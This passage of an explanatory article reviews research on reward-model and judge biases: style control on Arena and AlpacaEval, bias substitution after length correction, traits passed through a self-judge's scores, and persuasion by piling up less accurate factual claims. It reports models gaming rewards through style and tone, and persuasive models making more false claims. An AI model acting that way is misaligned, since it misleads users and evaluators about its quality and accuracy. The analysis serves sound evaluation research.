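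A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. Style features concern things like markdown, lists and punctuation, and alignment features concern ideas like honesty, ethics and safety. In the smaller model, training raised style features' share of active features from 19% to about 50% and lowered alignment features' share from 23% to about 13%. In the larger model, training raised the style share from 12% to about 42% and lowered the alignment share from 19% to about 9%.

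An active feature doesn't necessarily help with the training objective, so Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's changes to one group of features at a time. They also trained new adapters that couldn't use style features at all. A lower loss means a better fit to the preference data:

| Preference loss | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
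| After training | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Changes to alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

Switching off the style changes undid 58% of the smaller model's improvement and 21% of the larger model's, while switching off the alignment changes undid only 1% and 6%. So the adapters learned to satisfy the preference data largely through style, even though the training objective corrects for length.

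The new adapters are the closest thing here to a test of bias substitution. Without access to style features, the larger model's adapter still achieved 96% of the original improvement in loss, so other features worked almost as well. Those features seem to have done less harm. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common falsehoods, the larger model scored 62.8 instead of 62.1, and the smaller one scored 60.1 instead of 56.1. Removing one way to get a high score can apparently redirect optimization to others without making the model worse.

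But all the adapters damaged the models' writing. The larger model's LC win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% before training to 0.2% with the ordinary adapter and 5.6% with the one that couldn't use style features. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapters pushed features to extreme values because SimPO has no KL penalty. Models this damaged may not resemble those produced by ordinary preference tuning.

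The language model's feature labels also agreed only moderately with human labels, and the style group included features for code comments and other technical text. Weaker alignment features don't prove that a model is less honest, and the larger model's TruthfulQA score rose slightly with the ordinary adapter, from 61.0 to 62.1. The experiments don't compare SimPO with an objective that ignores length, so they can't show whether the length correction increased the reliance on style.

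### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

Some omitted features may be too obscure for anyone to think of controlling for them. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge could pass on a preference for an animal by scoring text unrelated to animals.

The students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They wrote lists of invented words or of numbers, under rules that prevented them from writing the animals' names. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, given a preference for one animal by either a system prompt ("You love elephants…") or fine-tuning. The reward for a list was its log-probability according to the judge. After 80 steps of GRPO, Kim and Choi measured how likely the student was to name one animal over another and compared this with the same measurement for a second student whose judge preferred the other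 animal.

Of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, list type and pair of animals, 17 showed a statistically reliable shift toward the judge's favorite. In six of these, the students had written only numbers. The effects were small. The largest changed the relative probability of the two animal names by about 18% between the paired students. Kim and Choi also sampled answers in 12 combinations. The students' choices changed in two of them, and neither change was reliable after correction for the number of tests.

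The judges passed on their preference through odd scoring patterns. They scored invented words higher if the words shared letters with the name of the judge's favorite animal, and the animal also affected whether a judge favored larger or smaller numbers. To confirm the cause, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list and trained each student on the average of the two scores. This removed the shift in both combinations they tested, although the students changed as much overall as before.

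Ordinary adjustments to the reward didn't block the effect. It persisted in the one combination where Kim and Choi divided the reward by the number of tokens, so it didn't depend on length. It also persisted in two combinations where they replaced the scores with ranks. An evaluator could in principle control for letter frequencies or the size of numbers, but would first have to know that they mattered.

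Kim and Choi also tried judges with a stated preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. After 80 steps, the students had shifted toward the judge's preference in four of 12 combinations and away from it in two. The students' choices between descriptions of themselves moved in the judge's direction by at most one percentage point.

These results apply mainly to a model that learns from a copy of itself. None of the 46 combinations with judges from the other model family showed a reliable shift, nor did any of the 16 with larger judges, which included one from each student's own family. Using a different model as the judge may therefore be a better defense than controlling for any list of style variables, though these tests could have missed a small effect.

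Some developers use a model to judge its own answers. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot had Kimi K2 compare pairs of its own answers on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. The model judged them by written rules, some of which Moonshot had added to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot also set a maximum length for each type of task, then cut off and penalized answers that exceeded it.

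This setup differs from Kim and Choi's because K2 judged answers by explicit rules and Moonshot kept updating the judge with results from tasks that have checkable answers. Kim and Choi's findings therefore don't show that K2 picked up hidden traits from its own judgments, but they do give a reason to check, since neither a length limit nor rules against known tricks would cover a preference nobody had noticed. Moonshot reports that the length limits made K2's answers more concise and still effective, but that doesn't show whether their tone changed.

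### Persuasion through factual claims

Some unmodeled features, such as the number of factual claims in an answer, look like substance. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that models became more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and that the claims then tended to be less accurate. The experiments didn't use style control, so they can't show that controlling for style causes this behavior. They are relevant because controls for length and markdown don't measure how many claims an answer makes or whether those claims are true.

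Nearly 77,000 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. A fact-checking model then rated the accuracy of the models' claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

In one part of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a form of best-of-N sampling. They trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. By the best-of-N formula, choosing from 12 replies applies at most 1.57 nats of optimization pressure, or about 11 nats over a seven-reply conversation.

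On two Llama models with basic chat training, this selection increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points, added 1.15 factual claims per conversation, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points in persuasion on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were more alike, so the reward model had fewer distinct options to select from. This fits the feature-shift formula, in which a feature that varies little is hard to change.

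Changing the prompt could raise persuasion by a similar amount. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points, or 27%, over simply telling it to persuade. With that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, versus fewer than 10 under other prompts, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims had no detectable extra effect on persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Users apparently responded to the amount of evidence without being able to tell how much of it was true.

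A length control might correct for part of this effect. The study counted claims per conversation, not per word, so some of the extra claims may reflect longer replies. But a model can also fit more claims into the same number of words, and adjusting for length or markdown would not correct for that.

Some evidence suggests that an ordinary reward model has this weakness. Lamparth and colleagues describe an independent audit of the Skywork reward model they used in their GRPO experiment. The auditors rewrote answers without changing their length, then compared the reward model's scores with a stronger language model's judgments. The reward model favored answers with invented supporting details or a made-up quotation from a named official, but the stronger model preferred the answers without them. The auditors caution that a policy doesn't necessarily learn every bias in its reward model.

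## What happens when models are selected by adjusted scores?

A developer who tests many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest adjusted score will usually get a better model. But part of that model's lead will come from style that the control missed, even if nobody trained on the score.

### The best of 27 variants

In a constructed example, a developer has 27 variants of one model and enough votes to know each adjusted rating exactly. True quality varies between variants with a standard deviation of 20 Elo points. The leftover style effect varies by 15 points. If the two are independent and follow normal distributions, the adjusted ratings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20^2+15^2}=25$ points. The highest of 27 normal draws is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner leads the average variant by about 50 points. Quality and style contribute to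 this lead in proportion to their variances:

$$\text{quality: } 50\times\frac{20^2}{25^2}=32 \qquad\qquad \text{style: } 50\times\frac{15^2}{25^2}=18$$

The selection still helps users, who get a model 32 points better than the average variant. Selecting by a perfect measure of quality would have given them one 40 points better. Selecting by the raw score would probably have done worse than selecting by the adjusted one. If style varied by 30 points before the adjustment, the variant with the highest raw rating would be 72 points above the average, but only 22 of those points would come from quality.

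The style effect left after adjustment matters more in comparisons with other developers. Suppose a rival submits a single model that is 40 points better than the average variant and has no style advantage. The selected variant scores 10 points higher than the rival's model, although the rival's model is 8 points better.

Testing fewer variants makes the lead smaller but doesn't change the share that comes from style. With two variants, the winner leads the average by 14 points, 5 of them from style. The share stays at 36% only because both effects follow normal distributions. If a few variants are much warmer than the rest, perhaps because the developer tuned them to please voters, a larger test is more likely to include one, so the style share can grow with the number of variants.

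### Private variants on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 anonymous models that Meta tested on Arena in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March. LMArena (2025) counted more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models up to April 2025. Arena didn't require developers to publish every result, so a company could test many variants and put only the best one on the leaderboard.

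Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's variants, so they simulated the benefit of testing many variants. The paper's main text gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while its summary gives about 100 points from testing 10. If variant scores are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between variants and the second about 65. The simulated gain therefore depends mostly on the assumed spread. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that this spread was arbitrary and had nothing to do with Arena's data.

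Singh and colleagues also ran two small tests on Arena itself. In the first, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from their company, Cohere. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. In the second, they submitted two different candidates for Aya-Vision-32B, which received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the difference between the identical copies' scores is noise because their confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, but a developer who published only the higher-scoring copy would still have temporarily gained 17 points. LMArena's stronger argument is that the gain disappears as new users vote on the published model. It estimates that the advantage is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and then shrinks toward zero.

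Fresh votes remove luck but not a lasting style effect, because new voters like a warm tone as much as the earlier ones did. Suppose voting noise adds a standard deviation of 12 points to the constructed example, about what the intervals in the Aya tests imply. The winner then leads by 55 points when selected, of which 29 come from quality, 16 from style and 10 from luck. New votes remove only the 10 points from luck.

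LMArena states that any sizable gain must come from real improvement in the model. This is true if improvement means whatever voters prefer, but style control exists to separate some of those preferences from quality. Under a rule introduced in September 2025, if a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, LMArena marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in. The rule guards against scores that are high by luck, but not against scores that are high because voters like the model's style.

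Developers can also collect the prompts that users send to their private variants on Arena and use them for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard has 500 fixed questions and uses a model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. If it does, a developer with many variants can choose the one that scores best and also train later variants to appeal to the same voters.

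### Llama 4 Maverick and sentiment control

The best-known case of a model tuned for Arena's voters seems at first to show optimization shifting from length and markdown to tone. Arena added its control for length and markdown in August 2024. In the following months, according to LMArena, new models seemed more emotionally expressive. Meta then entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Willison notes was not the model Meta released to the public.

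Arena called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and criticized Meta for not making this clearer, in a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) on April 8, 2025. Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the released version to the leaderboard. By April 2026, Arena's policy was to list only generally available models.

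LMArena introduced sentiment control in the same month as the dispute. It fitted the regression once with all the features and once with only emoji count and tone:

| Feature | Weight with all features | Weight with emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
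| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |

The difference between very positive and neutral tone is 0.088 in the smaller regression and 0.054 in the full one, where LMArena included length and markdown. So part of the apparent preference for warm answers was a preference for long or formatted ones, but about 60% of it remained. Controlling only for length and markdown would have left most of that 60% in the score. These weights probably underestimate the true effect because of errors in the tone labels.

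Emojis had almost no effect of their own, but adding them may still have helped a model. The classifier that labeled tone had the emojis in its input. If they made the classifier more likely to label an answer very positive, their benefit would appear in the weight for tone.

LMArena doesn't say how many places Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick lost with all these controls. Some of Grok-3's fall was already visible with the older control, which adjusts for length and markdown. In a copy of the leaderboard stored on Hugging Face on April 3, 2025, Grok-3 ranked first before that adjustment and third after it.

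The same copy shows that the raw ranking was the default, since the raw rank is in the first column and the style-controlled rank is in a separate one. When LMArena relaunched its website in May, it still described style control as one of the site's features. LMArena probably made the style-controlled ranking the default between April and July 2025.

Meta customized Maverick when Arena's most visible ranking was the raw one. The case shows that voters reward warmth, which the control omitted, and that at least one developer tuned a model to those voters. It doesn't show that the control pushed developers toward tone, because the raw score would have rewarded warmth even if Arena had never adjusted for length.

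To show that models changed in response to style control, researchers would need evidence from after the switch, such as new models becoming warmer while their answers stopped getting longer. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers votes from April to July 2025 and finds that the style weights stayed fairly stable. But those weights measure voters' preferences, which can stay the same while models change their style. The 140,000 conversations that LMArena released with the analysis include token and markdown counts but no tone labels, so researchers would first have to classify the answers by tone.

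### Does a higher adjusted score show that a model didn't exploit style?

Researchers sometimes treat the gap between a model's two scores as a test. If the score falls after style control, they conclude that the model relied on style, and if it rises, they conclude that the model's quality is genuine. The formula for omitted features shows why the second conclusion doesn't follow. Model A's raw lead over model B is $\Delta\beta+g\bar s+h\bar u$, where $\bar s$ is the average difference in length and $\bar u$ the average difference in warmth. The adjusted lead is $\Delta\beta+h(\bar u-\lambda\bar s)$. Subtracting the first from the second gives

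$$\text{adjusted lead}-\text{raw lead}=-(g+h\lambda)\,\bar s$$

True quality and average warmth cancel out of the gap between the raw and adjusted leads, so the gap depends only on how much the two models differ in length and on the length weight in the regression. The warm but brief model from the earlier example has a raw lead of 0.2 and an adjusted lead of 0.9. It would pass the test easily, although its entire adjusted lead comes from style. For win rates, the cancellation is only approximate because the logistic curve isn't a straight line.

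Results from 2024 fit this formula well. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, the paper that introduced the training method of that name, give both AlpacaEval scores and the average length for eight models. Sorted by length, they are:

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.1% | 40.5% | +11.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 1,571 | 38.1% | 51.1% | +13.0 |
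| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1,802 | 46.1% | 55.0% | +8.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO | 1,825 | 40.5% | 44.7% | +4.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, SimPO | 1,833 | 65.9% | 72.4% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 1,837 | 37.9% | 40.3% | +2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,899 | 25.3% | 26.0% | +0.7 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1,919 | 33.2% | 34.4% | +1.2 |

All eight models wrote shorter answers than the baseline's average of about 2,050 characters, and all eight gained from the adjustment. The models with the shortest answers gained most. Meng and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion from these figures that SimPO exploits length very little because it doesn't make answers much longer. That holds for the Llama model, whose answers became slightly shorter. Gemma's answers grew by 17%, but its LC win rate still rose by 21 points, so length can't explain most of its gain. Neither result shows whether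 training made the answers warmer or more confident.

A more recent example appears in Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. They derived written grading criteria from 70 preference pairs, had a model judge label data according to them, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the labels with DPO. They compared the result with a model trained on labels from a Skywork reward model:

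| Model | Arena-Hard, raw | Arena-Hard, adjusted | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before DPO | 51.3% | 42.8% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| DPO with Skywork labels | 55.1% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| DPO with the written criteria | 54.2% | 57.0% | 42.8% | 42.2% |

On Arena-Hard, style control lowered the Skywork-trained model's score by 4.8 points and raised the other model's by 2.8. Xie and colleagues attribute the loss to verbosity and the gain to genuine quality. But style control lowered the starting model's score by even more, 8.5 points. Training with Skywork labels raised the adjusted score by 7.5 points and the raw score by only 3.8. If the training had mainly taught the model to write longer answers, one would expect the raw score to rise more than the adjusted score.

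On AlpacaEval, by contrast, the Skywork-trained model went from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 3.3, which suggests that its answers did become longer. The model trained on the written criteria also lost 0.6 points.

The sign of the gap also depends on the baseline. The starting model lost 8.5 points on Arena-Hard but gained 2.7 on AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard compares it with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and AlpacaEval compares it with GPT-4 Turbo. On AlpacaEval, the length control raises the March 2023 version's win rate from 22.1% to 35.3%, so its answers are probably much shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's. The same answers can therefore count as long on one benchmark and short on the other.

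The results support the conclusion that the model trained on written criteria didn't need longer or more heavily formatted answers to score well on Arena-Hard. This is unsurprising, since its criteria included conciseness. Its adjusted lead over the Skywork-trained model was 6.7 points on Arena-Hard and 0.7 on AlpacaEval, but Xie and colleagues took all the other models' results from an earlier paper, so differences between the two papers' evaluations could account for some of the lead. They also didn't measure tone or confidence, which a judge that follows written criteria may still reward.

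### Adjusted win rates and human votes

Human votes provide a better check, because voters may not share all of a model judge's preferences. The correlation of 0.98 between AlpacaEval's LC ranking and Arena came from models that predated the adjusted score. The SimPO version of Gemma-2-9B came later and fits much less well. The Arena ranks below come from Meng and colleagues for the two Gemma models, as of September 16, 2024, and from LMSYS for the other two, as of late August:

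| Model | LC win rate | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it, SimPO | 72.4% | 25th |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 55.0% | 11th |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1% | 36th |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.5% | 16th |

The LC win rates, converted to log-odds, imply that the SimPO model would beat GPT-4 Turbo in roughly 68% of comparisons at equal length, but Arena voters ranked it 14 places below GPT-4 Turbo. They also ranked it below Claude 3 Opus, which had scored 32 points lower on AlpacaEval. Voters' preference for longer answers can't easily explain this, since Claude 3 Opus wrote much shorter answers than the SimPO model and still ranked higher.

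Part of the improvement was real, since Gemma rose from 36th place to 25th in human votes after the SimPO training and became the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The training can't be the only cause of the mismatch between LC win rate and Arena rank, because the original Gemma already had a higher LC win rate than Claude 3 Opus while ranking 20 places lower on Arena.

The two evaluations also use different questions. AlpacaEval's instructions are fixed, while Arena's users choose their own prompts, including long conversations and hard technical problems on which a small model may do badly. The SimPO model could be better than GPT-4 Turbo at AlpacaEval's instructions and worse at Arena's. Human votes on the AlpacaEval answers would help distinguish this explanation from a difference in taste between the judge and people. Without them, the comparison shows that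 a high LC win rate can greatly overstate a small tuned model's general standing, but not how much of the error comes from style.

### Do judge scores track facts and safety?

People can also prefer answers that are wrong, so some checks need questions with known answers. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, combined 19 such benchmarks into scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They compared these with scores from Arena-Hard's model judge for versions of Llama-3-8B trained on three instruction datasets, before and after DPO:

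| Training | Judge score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 |
| Tulu + DPO | 12.4 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 |
| Magpie + DPO | 40.8 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| UltraChat + DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 |

DPO raised both the judge score and safety in all three cases but lowered world knowledge by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Safety rose by 5.0 points for Magpie and by less than a point for the other two.

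Choosing the best of the six by judge score gives an even worse result. Magpie with DPO wins by a wide margin, although it is second to last on both world knowledge and instruction following. Tulu with DPO is better on all three measures, but its judge score is less than a third as high. Feuer and colleagues describe the winner's answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite.

These are raw scores, since Feuer and colleagues used the benchmark's standard settings without style control. A length adjustment would probably have reduced Magpie's lead, but it isn't designed to remove the effect of politeness. The six models' ranking after such an adjustment is unknown.

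To find out what drove the verdicts, Feuer and colleagues asked judges to rate each answer's style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and to give an overall preference. Averaged over four judges, the correlation across models between style and the overall score was 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, because a judge's overall preference for an answer may also raise its style rating, and better models often do well on several criteria at once.

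Changing the answers directly gives stronger evidence. Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of the Magpie model with DPO and measured how far its score fell:

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

In this test, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, penalized an unpleasant tone about seven times as heavily as a factual error. A moderate penalty for one wrong fact is partly reasonable, since most of the answer is still intact. Controlling for length could offset some of the loss from compression, but most of the penalty for sarcasm would probably remain in the adjusted score. If a developer's variants differ in both tone and accuracy, a judge with these preferences could easily select a pleasant variant that makes more mistakes.

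## Why do standard checks miss the shift?

Before training with a corrected reward, a developer usually tests the correction on a fixed set of answers. Such a test can't detect bias substitution, because the set contains no answers from a model trained on the corrected reward.

### A check that always passes

Suppose a developer regresses the reward on length and confidence over the audit distribution, gets a weight of $g$ on length, and subtracts $g$ times the length from every reward. Lamparth and colleagues show that repeating the regression on the same answers must then give a length weight of exactly zero and the same confidence weight as before. The developer would see no length effect and no other change, whatever happens later in training. Huang and colleagues' fitted length curve had a similar advantage when they checked it on the answers they had used to fit it.

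The unchanged confidence weight is no reassurance, because by the feature-shift formula confidence also moves through its correlation with length under the reference policy.

The size of the correction also depends on the audit answers. Lamparth and colleagues call this audit-distribution sensitivity. In one of their simulations, the reward curves upward with length, so a straight line fitted to short answers has a different slope from one fitted to longer answers. When they changed only the average length of the audit answers, by 1.5 standard deviations, the fitted length weight went from 1.0 to −1.4, and the effect of the correction on true quality went from −0.10 to +0.14.

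### Five possible outcomes

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies that start from the same reference policy and have the same KL penalty. Training on the original reward produces one, and training on the corrected reward produces the other. The outcome depends on whether true quality is higher in the second policy, and on whether the average of any other bias differs between the two:

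| Change in true quality | No other bias moves | Another bias moves |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Success with side effects |
| Same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Overcorrection can happen because the correction subtracts too much, in which case a weaker one would help. It can also happen because the feature carries real information about quality, in which case even a weak correction does damage.

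Whether substitution counts as harmful depends on how one measures quality. Lamparth and colleagues classify their GRPO experiment as harmful substitution because accuracy on TriviaQA fell while stated confidence rose. The same runs would count as neutral substitution if the measure were MMLU accuracy.

### One audit, four outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish between success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. They construct four cases with identical audit data but different outcomes.

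In all four cases, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and true quality is the third feature alone. The correction removes length. In the audit answers, the three features are independent and normally distributed. Only the reference policy changes from case to case, through its correlations between length and the other two features. With $\beta=1$ and each feature measured in its own standard deviations, the feature-shift formula gives the effect of the correction as minus the correlation with length:

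| Reference policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| C | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The original proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence in cases B and C, so confidence falls there instead of rising. The argument still holds because the definitions count a change in either direction.

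An evaluator who sees only the audit answers, their features and their rewards before and after the correction has the same data in all four cases. Any statistic computed from those data is therefore also the same, including ranking accuracy, the win rate on fixed pairs and the correlation between reward and true quality. A larger audit set or an extra test for sycophancy doesn't help if the answers still come from a fixed source.

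Knowing the true quality of every answer doesn't help either. In the proof, the evaluator has this knowledge, and quality is the same function of the answer in all four cases. But the evaluator doesn't know how often each trained policy will write each kind of answer, because that depends on the reference policy, which the audit data don't describe.

The theorem's main limit is that it relies on a mismatch between the audit answers and the reference policy. If the audit answers are a fair sample from the reference policy and the developer knows $\beta$, the developer can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy will do. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the reference policy rarely writes. The flattering phrase from the earlier example appears in one in a thousand of the reference policy's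 answers, so a sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of not containing it, and weighting can't recover the phrase from such a sample.

The theorem proves that misleading cases exist but doesn't show how common they are, so audit scores may still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained policies against ten reward models of varying accuracy, using other reward models as a proxy for true quality. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the performance of the resulting policy was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. A developer choosing among reward models would do much better with the benchmark than without it, but could still choose badly.

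### Rankings ignore the scale of the reward

Many audit scores also miss changes in the scale of the reward, even when the reference policy is known. Ranking accuracy, for example, depends only on which answer has the higher reward. If a correction halves every difference between rewards, accuracy stays the same, but the policy trains as if the KL penalty were twice as strong.

Removing a feature from the reward can raise or lower the reward's scale. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, length has a weight of 0.5, confidence and quality each have a weight of 1, and length correlates at −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with quality. The variance of the reward rises from 1.25 to 2 after the correction, because the length term had been partly canceling the other two. At $\beta=1$, removing the length term therefore raises the optimization pressure from 0.63 to 1 nat.

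### What information is enough?

A matching theorem states that an evaluator can identify the outcome by also examining the answers of both trained policies. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by changes in average quality and average bias between those policies. The evaluator can measure these averages and then look up the outcome in the table.

The theorem assumes that rewards and features are bounded, that no feature duplicates the others, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that real text only roughly satisfies the last condition. For example, a five-word answer can't contain many exclamation marks.

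In practice, the evaluator needs a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of the biases that matter, which are harder requirements to meet. If the list omits a bias, the evaluator can conclude only that no substitution occurred among the listed ones. Averages can also hide a change. A model that becomes overconfident on half its questions and equally underconfident on the rest has the same average confidence as before.

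The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to the LC win rate on AlpacaEval because this metric uses the trained model's own answers. It estimates the change in quality but doesn't show which other features changed. A higher LC win rate could therefore mean success, with or without side effects. If the judge also rewards confidence, it could also mean harmful substitution.

Even the adjustment for length is incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who asked one model for answers of different lengths and found that its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Useful content in the longer answers may explain some of that variation, as in Dubois and colleagues' similar tests.

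### Two published corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two corrections for length bias. One is Huang and colleagues' fitted curve, which they subtracted in full. The other, a linear probe introduced in *One Bias After Another*, works inside the reward model. It compares the model's internal activity on long and short answers to the same prompt, finds the average direction of the difference, and removes that direction before the model computes its score. *One Bias After Another* reports that the probe reduces the targeted biases without lowering the quality of the reward and needs little labeled data.

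For the re-test, the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models was used to select the answer it scored highest. By the best-of-N formula, this applies up to 3.2 nats of optimization pressure. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers. Lamparth and colleagues fitted the corrections on some of the prompts and tested them on 512 others from AlpacaEval and 807 others from GSM8K.

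On AlpacaEval, the curve did what a standard check would look for. The pooled correlation between reward and length, computed over the answers to all prompts together, fell from 0.316 to 0.037 in average absolute size. But best-of-N only ever compares answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation separately for each prompt and averaged the results. The win rates in this table show how often the choice made with the corrected reward beat the choice made with the original one, after AlpacaEval's length control:

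| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, original | With curve | With probe | LC win rate, curve | LC win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| RewardBench 2 Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
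| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

With the curve, the four newer reward models all ended up favoring shorter answers within prompts. Three of them had favored longer ones before, and in three of the four the new preference was stronger than the original one. On GSM8K, the curve had the opposite effect, and all five reward models ended up favoring longer answers:

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, original | With curve | With probe | Accuracy, original | With curve | With probe |
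|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| RewardBench 2 Llama 8B | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

The effects on quality were mostly small. With the curve, the LC win rate was reliably below 50% for two reward models and reliably above it for two others, in each case by less than two points. The largest loss on GSM8K was 3.6 points. There is therefore stronger evidence that the curve distorted the preference for length than that it made the chosen answers worse.

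The probe did better overall, with four reward models gaining on AlpacaEval. But it also produced the worst AlpacaEval result, a 46.2% win rate for the RewardBench 2 model, even though it had brought that model's within-prompt correlation almost to zero. This correction would also have passed a check for length bias within prompts. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure confidence, tone or any other bias in the chosen answers, so their re-test can't distinguish overcorrection from substitution.

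Huang and colleagues' training experiments are more favorable to the curve. They used corrected rewards to label preference pairs and trained two models with DPO, with two reward models each. In all four combinations, the LC win rate was 7 to 10 points higher than with DPO on the original rewards. The average score on eight other benchmarks was also higher, by 0.9 to 3.0 points, but still below its level before DPO. These results come from trained policies, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to them. But the average can hide a loss on a single benchmark, and Huang and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers became more confident or warmer.

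### How can the two correlations disagree?

A constructed example shows how a correction can remove the pooled correlation and create a bias within prompts. One prompt asks for a simple fact and the other for an explanation. The reward model gives higher scores to answers to the second prompt but doesn't care about length within either:

| Prompt | Length in words | Original reward | Corrected reward |
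|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 100 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Fact | 300 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Explanation | 500 | 3 | 1.0 |
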